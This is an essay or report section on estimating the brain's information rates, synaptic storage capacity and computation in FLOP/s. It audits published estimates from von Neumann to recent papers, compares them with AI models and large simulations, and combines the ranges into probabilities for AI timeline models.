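Some arguments are based on the information entering and leaving the whole brain. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. The rate is similar for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The cube has 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits, and an expert who studies it for 5.5 seconds takes in about 12 bits per second.

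Zheng and Meister estimate that one cone, a photoreceptor used in daylight, has a capacity of about 270 bits per second. Together, the six million cones in one eye could carry 1.6 × 10^9 bits per second, more than 100 million times the information rate of behaviour.

In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that Zheng and Meister's low figure reflects deliberate choices and leaves out the continuous control of the body. Zheng and Meister count which key a typist presses, for example, but not how she moves her fingers or keeps her balance. If the brain set 100 muscles to one of eight levels ten times a second, its output could reach 3,000 bits per second, though the true rate would be lower because muscles work together. The objection is a good one if the question is how much the brain controls, but 10 bits per second remains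 a reasonable estimate of how fast people make choices in tasks like typing.

Neither figure limits how much computation happens inside the brain. The language model in the earlier example, writing at the speed of speech, produces about 12 bits per second but performs 3.3 × 10^11 FLOP/s, or nearly 30 billion FLOPs per bit.

Factoring makes the gap clearer. In 2020 a team led by Fabrice Boudot factored RSA-250, a number with 250 digits, or 829 bits, into its two primes. At 10 bits per second, reading the number takes 83 seconds and writing one factor takes another 42. The other factor follows by division. But the calculation took the equivalent of about 2,700 years of work by a single processor core. At a billion operations per second, that comes to 8.5 × 10^19 operations. A machine that did them all in those 125 seconds would run at about 7 × 10^17 operations per second. That is above the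 top of Carlsmith's main range, yet the machine would communicate no faster than Zheng and Meister's typist.

The same is true of a single neuron, which weakens any upper bound based on communication between neurons. Christiano points out that a neuron could, in principle, receive a hard logic problem through its synapses, such as whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a long formula, and signal the answer with a single spike. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 combinations to check, and computer scientists broadly agree that no method avoids a search of roughly this kind for every formula. There are good reasons to doubt that real neurons do anything like this, but those reasons depend on how neurons work internally, which can't be determined by counting the bits that travel along their axons.

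## Estimating how much the brain can store

Estimates of the brain's storage capacity range from 10^9 bits (125 megabytes) to more than 10^20 bits. Much of this disagreement comes from confusing three quantities: the number of states the brain's hardware could be in, the information a network of neurons can recall, and the information a person has actually learned.

### How many sizes a synapse can have

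Most excitatory synapses in the cortex and hippocampus sit on dendritic spines, and a spine with a larger head usually has a stronger synapse. The range of sizes alone doesn't show how much a synapse can store, because some of the variation could be random. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) measured the random part using pairs of synapses that one axon makes on the same dendrite. Both synapses receive the same spikes and share the same stretch of dendrite, so if experience sets their strength, they should end up the same size. Any difference in size shows how imprecisely the brain sets synaptic strength.

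Bartol et al. (2015) reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres and measured its 287 complete spines. Adding tissue from two more rats gave them 17 usable pairs of spines that shared both an axon and a dendrite. The spread in head volume within a typical pair was only 8.3% of the pair's average, although the largest heads were 60 times the size of the smallest. Spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites were no more similar in size than random pairs.

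Bartol and colleagues counted two sizes as distinguishable if an ideal observer could tell them apart 69% of the time. With a spread of 8.3%, each size has to be about 17% larger than the one below it:

log 60 ÷ log 1.17 = 26 sizes

log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits

They call this a minimum, because errors in measuring the spines would make the pairs look less alike than they are. But 69% is a lenient standard. If sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, allowing for confusion between neighbouring sizes reduces the information to about 3.6 bits.

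The same group later revised the method in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024). Using ten pairs from the original block, they found a typical spread of 12%, up from 8.3%. Most of the increase seems to come from a standard correction for small samples, which multiplies the spread within a pair by 1.4. They then sorted all the spines into bins 12% wide and filled 24 bins. If every size were equally common, 24 bins would give 4.59 bits, but some sizes are much more common than others, which lowers the estimate to 4.1 bits. The new method is less sensitive to outliers. Adding one very large spine from another study raises its count from 24 to 25, while the old method's count rises from 26 to 39, though that adds only 0.6 bits.

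These figures may not apply to the whole brain, because the number of bits varies with location and recent activity. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* (Samavat 2022) found ten synapse sizes, or about 3 bits, in another layer of the hippocampus, and only after stimulation had strengthened the synapses.

If each synapse stores 4.7 bits, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses could hold 4.7 × 10^14 to 4.7 × 10^15 bits, or about 60 to 600 terabytes. The earlier region-by-region count of 1.6 × 10^14 synapses gives 94 terabytes.

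Published totals sometimes go wrong at this step. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10^15 bytes but describes 4.7 as the number of states per synapse, which would be only 2.2 bits. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* gives 7.48 × 10^18 bytes, or about 47,000 bytes per synapse. That total comes from a theoretical model in which clusters of neurons store information as repeating patterns of electrical activity, but nobody has shown that the brain stores memories this way on that scale.

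### What a network can recall

A synapse's exact strength is hard to read because transmitter release is random. Bartol and colleagues calculate that if a spike has a 10% chance of releasing transmitter, it takes about 1,300 spikes to average out the randomness to within 8.3%. At one spike per second, that is 22 minutes. People can recall a name in a second or two, so the brain has to combine rough signals from many synapses.

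Theorists estimate how much information a whole network can recall by storing random patterns in a model network, prompting it with a damaged copy of one, and measuring how much of the original it recovers. *Structural Plasticity, Effectual Connectivity, and Memory in Cortex* defines capacity as the total information recovered divided by the number of synapses.

The best-known model is the one John Hopfield published in 1982. It has N neurons, all connected to one another, and a pattern x assigns each neuron either +1 (active) or −1 (silent). The weight between neurons i and j is

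w_ij = (1/N) × the sum of x_i x_j over all stored patterns

so two neurons that are usually in the same state support each other. During recall, each neuron repeatedly adds up its weighted inputs and switches to +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky showed that this works, with a few errors, for up to about 0.138N patterns. Each pattern has N bits and the network has about N² synapses:

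0.138N × N ÷ N² = 0.138 bits per synapse

A network of 10,000 neurons could therefore store about 1,380 patterns. Adding even a few more can destroy the network's ability to recall any of them, according to *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues, 2014).

Hopfield's learning rule is simple, and a better one could store more. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner calculated the most any rule could store. Even with infinitely precise weights, a threshold neuron with N inputs can learn the right yes-or-no answer for at most 2N random patterns, or 2 bits per synapse. When each weight can take only two values, the limit is about 0.83N patterns.

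| Model | Most bits per synapse | Total for 1.6 × 10^14 synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Hopfield's rule | 0.138 | 2.8 terabytes |
| On-or-off synapses, very few neurons active (Willshaw) | 0.69 | 14 terabytes |
| Best possible weights with two values (Gardner's method) | 0.83 | 17 terabytes |
| Best possible weights of any precision (Gardner) | 2 | 40 terabytes |

An estimate of one bit or less per synapse doesn't contradict Bartol's 4.7 bits, because a synapse can have 26 sizes while the network recalls much less than 4.7 bits from it. Finer control over each synapse would help little. By Gardner's result, going from two possible values to infinitely many raises the limit only from 0.83 to 2 bits per synapse.

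These limits don't translate directly into a number of memories. If only a few neurons are active in each pattern, the network can store many more patterns, but each contains less information. *Population sparseness determines strength of Hebbian plasticity for maximal memory lifetime* (2026) notes that the settings that store the most patterns don't necessarily store the most information per synapse.

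Nicolas Brunel and colleagues applied Gardner's approach to a real cell type in 2004. They estimated that a rat's Purkinje cell could learn up to 40,000 associations between inputs and outputs, or 5 kilobytes. With roughly 200,000 inputs per cell, that is about 0.2 bits per synapse.

Real synapses also have a maximum and minimum size, so learning something new partly erases what they stored before. Barrett and van Rossum's *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* (2008) reports that this overwriting does not necessarily reduce capacity, because a neuron with fewer than a certain number of synapses stores about as much as one whose synapses have no size limits. The paper describes this threshold as comparable to the number of synapses in real neurons.

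### Whether wiring stores information

The models above have fixed connections, but the brain also grows and removes synapses. Knoblauch and colleagues give an example in which 49 synapses connect seven neurons to seven others. After the network has stored its memories, 21 of the synapses are still silent, and removing them doesn't change what the network recalls. The network then stores the same information with 28 synapses instead of 49, and part of that information is in which neurons are not connected.

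Knoblauch and colleagues argue that wiring might store far more per synapse than weights do, because a new synapse has so many possible partners. Specifying one neuron among 100,000 neighbours takes 16.6 bits, but a neuron's connections have no order, so counting 16.6 bits for every synapse overstates the total. If a neuron connects to 7,000 of the 100,000, specifying which ones takes about 5.2 bits per synapse. Adding this to Bartol's 4.7 bits would roughly double the hardware total. Including which branch of the receiving neuron each synapse connects to would raise it further.

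It's less clear how much of this freedom the brain uses for learning. *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference* cites turnover of up to 15% of spines a day in rodents' sensory cortex and 5% in their motor cortex, much faster than the 3% to 5% every two weeks in the adult mice mentioned earlier. But a spine that appears and disappears by chance stores nothing, so the turnover rate doesn't show how much information the wiring stores.

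### What people remember

The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated memory capacity by testing people rather than by studying the brain's physical structure. *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer 1986) used measured rates of learning and forgetting, along with the amount of information that tasks require, to get estimates of around 10^9 bits for an adult.

*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes experiments, analysed by Landauer, in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so even a vague memory counted. Comparing their scores with those of people who had never seen the material corrected for guessing. For example, someone who studies a picture for five seconds and can later reliably pick it out of 1,024 has retained 10 bits, or 2 bits per second of study. Landauer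 found a rate close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material. Over 70 years of 16-hour days, without forgetting, that adds up to 2.9 × 10^9 bits, or about 370 megabytes.

Later results are broadly consistent. In 2008 Timothy Brady and colleagues showed people 2,500 pictures of objects for three seconds each and estimated that the viewers retained at least 13.8 bits per picture, or 4.6 bits per second. The New York Times (2024) describes a competition record of 1,467 ones and zeros memorised in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second. Even at that rate, a lifetime of memorising would come to less than a gigabyte.

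Landauer's figure is about 750,000 times smaller than the 94 terabytes of hardware capacity. The limits on recall explain only a small part of this gap, since even Hopfield's rule would allow 2.8 terabytes. Much of the rest is probably knowledge that the tests don't measure. Merkle points out that Landauer left out skills such as riding a bicycle. Landauer's total also leaves out the synapses used to recognise objects, even though a person can store a picture in 14 bits only because her brain already has this ability.

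Landauer suggested that spare capacity makes human recall flexible and creative. If he is right, a machine with room for only 10^9 bits could not use its knowledge as people do. His estimate is therefore good evidence of how much people can report, but not of how much memory a brain-like machine needs.

The mathematician John von Neumann made the opposite assumption in *The Computer and the Brain* (1958), that the brain never truly forgets anything. He allowed each of 10^10 neurons 14 bits per second for 60 years, or about 2 × 10^9 seconds:

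14 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^9 = 2.8 × 10^20 bits

Merkle calls this estimate almost certainly too high. It measures the signals that pass through the brain and would require each of 1.6 × 10^14 synapses to store 1.75 million bits.

### Comparison with AI models

An AI model's parameters are its closest equivalent to synaptic weights. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained small language models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them only by memorising. As they added data, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised this limit only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

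Morris's 3.6 bits per parameter and Bartol's 4.7 bits per synapse measure different things. Morris measured how much information a model can reproduce, so his figure should be compared with the network limits of 0.138 to 2 bits. Bartol's figure should be compared with the 16 bits that a parameter occupies in memory.

Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about 10^12 parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise 450 gigabytes, though this extrapolates far beyond Morris's largest models, which had only about 1.5 billion parameters. The result is 3,600 times Landauer's estimate and less than a sixth of what the brain could recall under Hopfield's rule. Large models can therefore store many more facts than any person, despite having about 160 times fewer parameters than the brain has synapses.

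### When memory is the tighter limit

In 2005, Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons and nearly 10^15 synapses on a cluster of 27 processors. The cluster didn't have enough memory to store the synapses, so the simulation had to recreate them at every time-step. A program can do this by following a fixed procedure, such as a random-number generator that always starts from the same seed. Simulating one second of brain activity took 50 days, more than four million times slower than real time.

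Recreating synapses from a recipe saves memory by doing more arithmetic, but it can't preserve anything the network learns, because each synapse returns with its original weight. Once experience has changed the weights, the computer has to store either the new weights or the changes.

The simple model of transmission and learning in the earlier worked example needs 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is within the peak 16-bit speed of one Rubin GPU. But storing 1.6 × 10^14 weights at one byte each takes 160 terabytes, or the memory of about 560 of these GPUs. The computer may also have to record which neurons each synapse connects. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, or about 5 bytes, which raises the total to 960 terabytes and 3,300 GPUs. *On human nanoscale synaptome* points out that a map that includes the position and shape of each synapse takes even more storage.

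A machine that only has to match the brain's abilities could need much less memory. If 10^12 parameters of 16 bits were enough, they would take up 2 terabytes and fit on seven Rubin chips. The shortage of memory is most serious for people who want to copy the brain synapse by synapse.

### What the genome can specify

The human genome has about 3.1 billion DNA letters. Each is one of four, so it holds 2 bits, for a total of 6.2 × 10^9 bits or 775 megabytes. That is about 1/120,000 of the 94 terabytes of synaptic capacity, so the genome can't specify the strength of every synapse. Instead, it must encode general rules for how types of cell grow and connect, while experience and chance determine the details.

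Learning doesn't necessarily supply the other 94 terabytes. A rule such as "connect at random to nearby cells of this type" can set up billions of synapses with very little information, and random differences between those synapses take up capacity without representing any knowledge. The genome is about six times the size of Landauer's estimate, so it could still encode a great deal of inborn ability. Zador argued in 2019 that animals depend heavily on inborn structure, which evolution has compressed into rules short enough to fit in the genome. An artificial network that starts with random weights has to get the equivalent structure from its designers or its training data.

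## Auditing published estimates since von Neumann

In 1990 Carver Mead, an electrical engineer who pioneered brain-inspired chips, wrote that the brain has about 10^16 synapses, that a nerve pulse reaches each one about ten times a second, and that the brain therefore performs about 10^16 operations per second. Multiplying his two figures gives 10^17. Both figures also look too high today, the number of synapses by a factor of about 60 and the rate by a factor of at least 10.

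Many published figures come from a multiplication like Mead's. To check one, look for the unit, the number of synapses, the firing rate, the number of operations allowed for each synaptic event, the level of detail in the model, and where the inputs came from. Nick Bostrom's 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* is a good one to practise on. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal:

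10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17

Bostrom reported his estimate as about 10^17 operations per second, although the product of his factors is in bits per second. His 5 × 10^14 synapses are about three times as many as the earlier region-by-region count. His model gives each synapse a single strength and leaves out dendrites and learning, and its inputs are round numbers. Most of the error comes from using a peak firing rate as an average. At 1 Hz, his other factors give 2.5 × 10^15 bits per second.

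### The record

The table lists well-known estimates in date order. Merkle's two figures come from a 1989 article on the brain's energy limits, and Tegmark's from his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) gives a separate figure for each of eight levels of detail.

| Year | Estimate | Basis | Operations per second, unless stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Von Neumann | Signals reaching 10^10 neurons | 1.4 × 10^11 bits per second |
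| 1989 | Merkle | Synapse count | 10^16 |
| 1989 | Merkle | Energy per nerve impulse | 2 × 10^15 |
| 1990 | Mead | Synapse count | 10^16 |
| 1998 | Moravec | Scaling up from the retina | 10^14 |
| 1998 | Bostrom | Synapse count | 10^17 |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | Synapse count | 2 × 10^16 |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | Scaling up from brain regions | 10^14 to 10^16 |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | Synapse count with detailed neurons | 10^19 |
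| 2006 | Tuszynski | States of microtubules | 10^28 |
| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulation at eight levels of detail | 10^15 to 10^43 |
| 2010 | Sarpeshkar | Synapse count with time course and learning | 6 × 10^16 |
| 2017 | Tegmark | Synapse count | 10^15 |
| 2019 | Drexler | Comparison with AI programs | Below 10^15 |
| 2020 | Carlsmith | Synaptic events and firing decisions | 10^13 to 10^17 |
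| 2025 | *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | Synapse count at maximum firing rates | 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 |

The estimates range from 10^11 to 10^43, but the two ends measure different things. The plain synapse counts from 1989 to 2017 all lie between 10^15 and 10^17. AI Impacts gives a range of 10^12 to 10^28 for published estimates, but warns that it has not reviewed them and that some don't look credible. The middle of this range means very little because Tuszynski's microtubule-based estimate sets the upper end.

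Von Neumann's figure is the easiest to misread because it is a rate of incoming signals. He supposed that a sensory receptor can take in about 14 distinct impressions per second, counted each as one bit, and treated all 10^10 neurons as receptors, which gives about 10^11 bits per second. Christiano also estimated a signal rate, and his figure of about 10 bits per second sent by each neuron is close to von Neumann's 14. Reading von Neumann's total as 10^11 FLOP/s would imply that a neuron with thousands of inputs does only 14 operations per second.

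Merkle's energy calculation is more interesting than his synapse count because it uses different evidence. In an insulated axon, a spike jumps between gaps in the insulation about a millimetre apart. Merkle put the energy for one jump at 5 × 10^-15 joules and the brain's power at 10 watts, which allows 2 × 10^15 jumps per second. To convert jumps into synaptic operations, he guessed that a signal passes about one synapse per millimetre. He reasoned that a person recognises an image in 100 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to cross perhaps 100 synapses and travel 100 millimetres. The guess is weak, but the resulting 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second is only two and a half times the 8 × 10^14 events per second that 20 watts would support at 26 femtojoules each.

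### The same sums with common inputs

The next table breaks the estimates based on synapse counts into their factors. The last column recalculates each estimate using the earlier worked example's 2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.5 Hz firing rate, but keeps the author's number of operations per event.

| Estimate | Synapses | Rate (Hz) | Operations per event | Product | With common inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
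| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 | 10^14 |
| Mead, 1990 | 10^16 | 10 | 1 | 10^17 | 10^14 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 2005, detailed neurons | 10^14 | 200 | 1,000 | 2 × 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 2.4 × 10^14 | 5 | 50 | 6 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^15 |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 1 | 10^15 | 10^14 |
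| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, upper figure | 8.6 × 10^14 | 2,000 | 1 | 1.7 × 10^18 | 10^14 |

Six of these estimates allow between 1 and 5 operations per event. Their original products differ by a factor of about 1,700, but only by a factor of 5 when calculated with the same inputs. The remaining difference reflects disagreement about how much computation a synaptic event needs, which counting synapses cannot settle. Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per event in 2005 to cover nonlinear effects in dendrites, and this allowance alone keeps his higher figure at 10^17.

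The audit lowers every figure in the table by a factor of between 10 and 17,000, so averaging the published numbers would not cancel their errors. The firing rate is usually the main source of error. Kurzweil got 200 Hz from the five milliseconds a neuron takes to reset, as if every neuron fired again as soon as it could. Tegmark's 1 Hz is the only rate close to what Lennie's energy budget allows. In an endnote, Tegmark warned that spike timing and the workings of small parts of neurons might push the requirement above 10^15, and his main text gives about 10^17 as the typical published figure for simulating a brain.

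Merkle, Mead and Kurzweil all published figures close to 10^16, but the agreement is a coincidence and doesn't confirm the figure. Merkle used ten times as many synapses as Kurzweil and a twentieth of the firing rate, which gave a similar product. Mead reached his figure by making a multiplication error.

The people who made these estimates also relied on one another. Bostrom's range ran from 10^14, which was Moravec's retina estimate, to 10^17. Kurzweil used the same Moravec estimate in 2005. Merkle took part in the workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap.

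### The emulation roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom asked what it would take to scan a particular brain and run a model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. They call this emulation and distinguish it from simulation, which reproduces only some of a system's properties. Emulation is a more demanding target than Carlsmith's, which any program that performs the tasks can meet.

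Sandberg and Bostrom didn't know how detailed an emulation needs to be, so they listed 11 levels of detail and estimated the processing required for eight of them. Each estimate multiplies the number of things the model tracks by the FLOPs for one update and the number of updates per second.

| Level | What the model tracks | Number | FLOPs per update | Updates per second | Published FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
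| 3 | Connections between groups of neurons | 10^13 | 1 | 100 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Synapses in a network of spiking neurons | 10^15 | 10 | 1,000 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Electrical state of small pieces of neurons | 10^15 | 1,000 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules | 10^18 | 1,000 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins | 10^19 | 1,000 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 1,000 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
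| 9 | Locations of protein complexes | 10^21 | 1,000 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^25 | 1,000 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

The factors for level 4 multiply to 10^19, ten times the published figure. The published figure may be based on 10^14 synapses, or on one FLOP per update. With 2 × 10^14 synapses, the remaining factors give 2 × 10^18. The discrepancy matters because level 4 is the entry other writers are most likely to borrow.

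Level 5 may also contain a tenfold error. The roadmap gives 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond for each piece of neuron, which matches the Hodgkin-Huxley model's 1,200 FLOPs per millisecond. The 1,000 FLOPs already cover ten steps of 0.1 milliseconds each, so multiplying them by 10,000 steps per second, instead of 1,000 milliseconds per second, counts every step ten times. The corrected figure would be 10^21.

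Participants in an informal poll at the workshop, held in Oxford in 2007, generally favoured levels 4 to 6, which run from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Two thought a less detailed model might be enough, and two thought parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. The poll shows what a small group interested in emulation expected, but it doesn't establish that a machine needs 10^18 FLOP/s to match human abilities, which is a different question.

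The roadmap also projected when a million dollars would buy enough processing for each level. For level 4, it gave 2019 if supercomputer trends continued and 2042 based on trends in ordinary computers. A tenfold improvement takes 3.7 and 6.4 years on those trends, respectively, so correcting level 4 to 10^19 moves the dates to about 2023 and 2048. The 2019 date was too optimistic even for the published figure. In 2020 Carlsmith put the price of a V100 chip at about $10,000, so a million dollars bought roughly 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the published level 4 figure.

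Zanichelli and colleagues quote the roadmap's range as 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, leaving out level 10. For their own estimates, they specify two models and count the operations in each. One has integrate-and-fire neurons and simple synapses. The other divides each neuron into five compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley channels and adds short-term plasticity. This is better practice than quoting the range, because a reader can see what each figure includes.

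### Simulations that people have run

Large simulations seem to avoid this multiplication, since someone has already built and run the model. The table omits Izhikevich's 2005 simulation, described earlier.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM cat-scale cortex, 2009 | 1.6 × 10^9 | 8.9 × 10^12 | 147,456 processor cores |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.7 × 10^9 | 1.04 × 10^13 | 82,944 processors |
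| Digital Brain, 2024 | 8.6 × 10^10 | 4.8 × 10^13 | 14,012 GPUs |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 × 10^6 | 2.6 × 10^10 | 145,728 nodes |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 8.6 × 10^10 | 10^14 | 18,432 nodes |

In 2013, the K computer, a Japanese supercomputer, took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity, or 2,400 times slower than real time. IBM's run was about 640 times slower than real time for each hertz of average firing rate, so doubling the firing rate doubled the run time. *CORTEX* (2024), a paper about another brain simulator, also lists a K computer model of a human-scale cerebellum with 68 billion neurons. It ran 578 times slower than real time, despite having 40 times as many neurons as the 2013 network. Most were granule cells, which have very few inputs each.

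Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, describe the largest network in the table, which ran on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. They used brain scans to divide the cortex into 18,432 small blocks and the rest of the brain into 1,536. They set the number of neurons in each block by its volume of grey matter, and used a scan of the brain's fibres to set the chance that neurons in one block connect to neurons in another. The neurons are integrate-and-fire point neurons with no learning at their synapses.

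The program sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. It is tempting to read this as the speed a human brain requires, but it measures how fast the machine worked, and the machine need not have kept up with a brain. The main part of the run took about 2,900 seconds:

2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s × 2,900 seconds = 7 × 10^19 FLOPs

If those FLOPs produced one second of brain activity, the model would need 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s to run in real time, compared with 7 × 10^17 if they produced 100 seconds. A simulation's FLOP/s therefore can't be used to estimate the brain's capacity until it is multiplied by the slowdown.

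The hardware's 18,432 nodes have a combined peak of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, of which the simulation used about 1%. Feng and colleagues explain that delivering spikes mostly means waiting for memory. The average message between processes was 357 bytes, but the network's links need packets of several thousand bytes to approach full speed. To save memory, the team also developed a way to regenerate synapses, as Izhikevich did, instead of storing them. In a test on part of the brain, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of the original.

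Simulations also differ greatly in how much detail they include for each neuron, which a neuron count doesn't show. The mouse simulation on Fugaku had about a ten-thousandth as many neurons as CerebroSim, but it used biophysical neuron models, and the machine sustained an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That is about 8 × 10^8 FLOP/s per neuron, nearly 3,000 times as much as in CerebroSim.

None of these networks can do what a brain of the same size does. The K computer's neurons were connected at random because the 2013 run was meant to test the software. In CerebroSim, the scans constrain which regions connect, but the connections between individual neurons are random and the synaptic weights are drawn from normal distributions. Two people with similar scans would therefore get similar networks, even if they had learned different things. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they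 thought there was too little evidence to set its parameters across the whole brain. They show that the simulated neurons fire differently under normal and epileptic conditions, which may be useful for studying disease but falls far short of performing a task.

The cerebellar model did somewhat better, producing plausible activity during a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene. But that reflex is a small part of what a cerebellum does, and a large network with the wrong connections is not evidence of how much computation the brain requires.

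### Recent figures and their sources

The 2025 paper *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* reports 86 petaFLOPS to 1.72 exaFLOPS (8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s). Its supplement multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs per spike, roughly one addition per synapse, and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second. The firing rate comes from the refractory period, the fraction of a millisecond after a spike when a neuron cannot fire again.

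This estimate is a clear example of the peak-rate error. At Lennie's estimate of 240 picojoules per spike, the 16 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex would use 3.8 kilowatts if they all fired at 1,000 Hz. At 1 Hz, the paper's other factors give 8.6 × 10^13 to 8.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, in line with the other estimates based on synapse counts.

A second calculation in the same paper produces its highest figure, 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It starts from the brain's supposed storage capacity of about 7.5 × 10^18 bytes and assumes that the brain processes all of it every 50 milliseconds, in operations that each handle three 64-bit numbers. The storage figure assumes that a neuron can distinguish moments one Planck time apart, or 5 × 10^-44 seconds. For a membrane that responds over 20 milliseconds, this amounts to 138 bits of precision, whereas timing spikes to the nearest millisecond would give just over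 4. According to the paper, the real limit is unknown but may lie between attoseconds and picoseconds. Even a picosecond is a billion times shorter than a millisecond.

Other recent papers take their figure from earlier work. Shiller openly relies on Carlsmith for 10^15 FLOP/s, as does the economic model *GATE*. That is reasonable, but it means the 10^15 in all three sources rests on a single judgement. Papers also tend to drop caveats when they repeat the number, and a reader can easily mistake Carlsmith's hedged judgement for a measurement.

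*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* has weaker support from its citations. It cites Sandberg and Bostrom along with Levy and Calvert for its range of 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap has levels at 10^15 and 10^18 but none in between, and Levy and Calvert's figures are in bits. Neither source derives the paper's central value of 10^16 FLOP/s.

Copying can also introduce new errors. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) suggest limiting an AI system's hardware to roughly human capacity to make it safer. They give Moravec's estimate as 100 MIPS (10^8 instructions per second), but his figure was 100 million MIPS, a million times higher. In the next sentence they repeat Bostrom's 10^17, so anyone setting a limit from that paragraph would have to choose between two numbers that differ by a factor of a billion.

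### The "one exaFLOP" brain

Popular articles often say that the brain performs an exaFLOP (10^18 operations per second) on 20 watts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has published a version of this claim that compares the brain with a supercomputer needing a million times as much power.

The exaFLOP figure has several possible origins, all of which describe what a particular kind of simulation would need rather than a measurement of a brain. One is level 4 of the roadmap, though its own factors give 10^19. Another is IBM's 2009 paper, which extrapolated from the cat-scale simulation that running a human-scale cortex in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s. Tegmark attributes a similar figure, 1,000 petaFLOPS, to Markram. The simulation requirement was later restated as a claim that the brain itself performs an exaFLOP.

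The K computer run helped to spread the idea. Markus Diesmann, one of the scientists behind it, argued that if a petascale machine could represent 1% of the brain's network, an exascale machine should be able to simulate all of it. He was talking about fitting the network into the computer, not about running it at the speed of a brain. The K computer had a peak of about 10^16 FLOP/s, so a network 100 times as large, running 2,400 times as fast, would by simple proportion need

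10^16 × 100 × 2,400 = 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s

That figure is no better as an estimate of the brain, because it includes all the time the processors spent waiting for data.

A computer needs to run at one exaFLOP per second to do 5 FLOPs for each of 2 × 10^14 synapses every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. If it computes only when spikes arrive, at 10^14 events per second, the same speed allows 10,000 FLOPs per event, which is 100 times Carlsmith's maximum for transmission.

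## Combining the estimates and using them in AI timeline models

The low end of the familiar range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s comes from multiplying the lowest values of all the inputs, and the high end comes from multiplying the highest. A forecaster also needs to know how likely each part of the range is. A 25% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^17 FLOP/s is a reason to plan for that case, but a 0.4% chance mostly isn't.

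### From ranges to probabilities

Take the usual ranges of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 1 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event. Treat each as a 90% range, with a 5% chance that the true value is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. Assume too that each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and that the three errors are independent. Multiplying the middle values gives the median:

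10^14.5 × 10^-0.5 × 10^1 = 10^15 FLOP/s

The ranges extend 0.5, 0.5 and 1 orders of magnitude either side of their middles. Independent errors partly cancel, so these half-widths combine through their squares:

√(0.5² + 0.5² + 1²) = 1.22 orders of magnitude

The 90% range for the product is therefore 10^13.78 to 10^16.22, or 6 × 10^13 to 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. This is much narrower than 10^13 to 10^17 because the three inputs are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction. The product has about a 0.4% chance of exceeding 10^17 FLOP/s.

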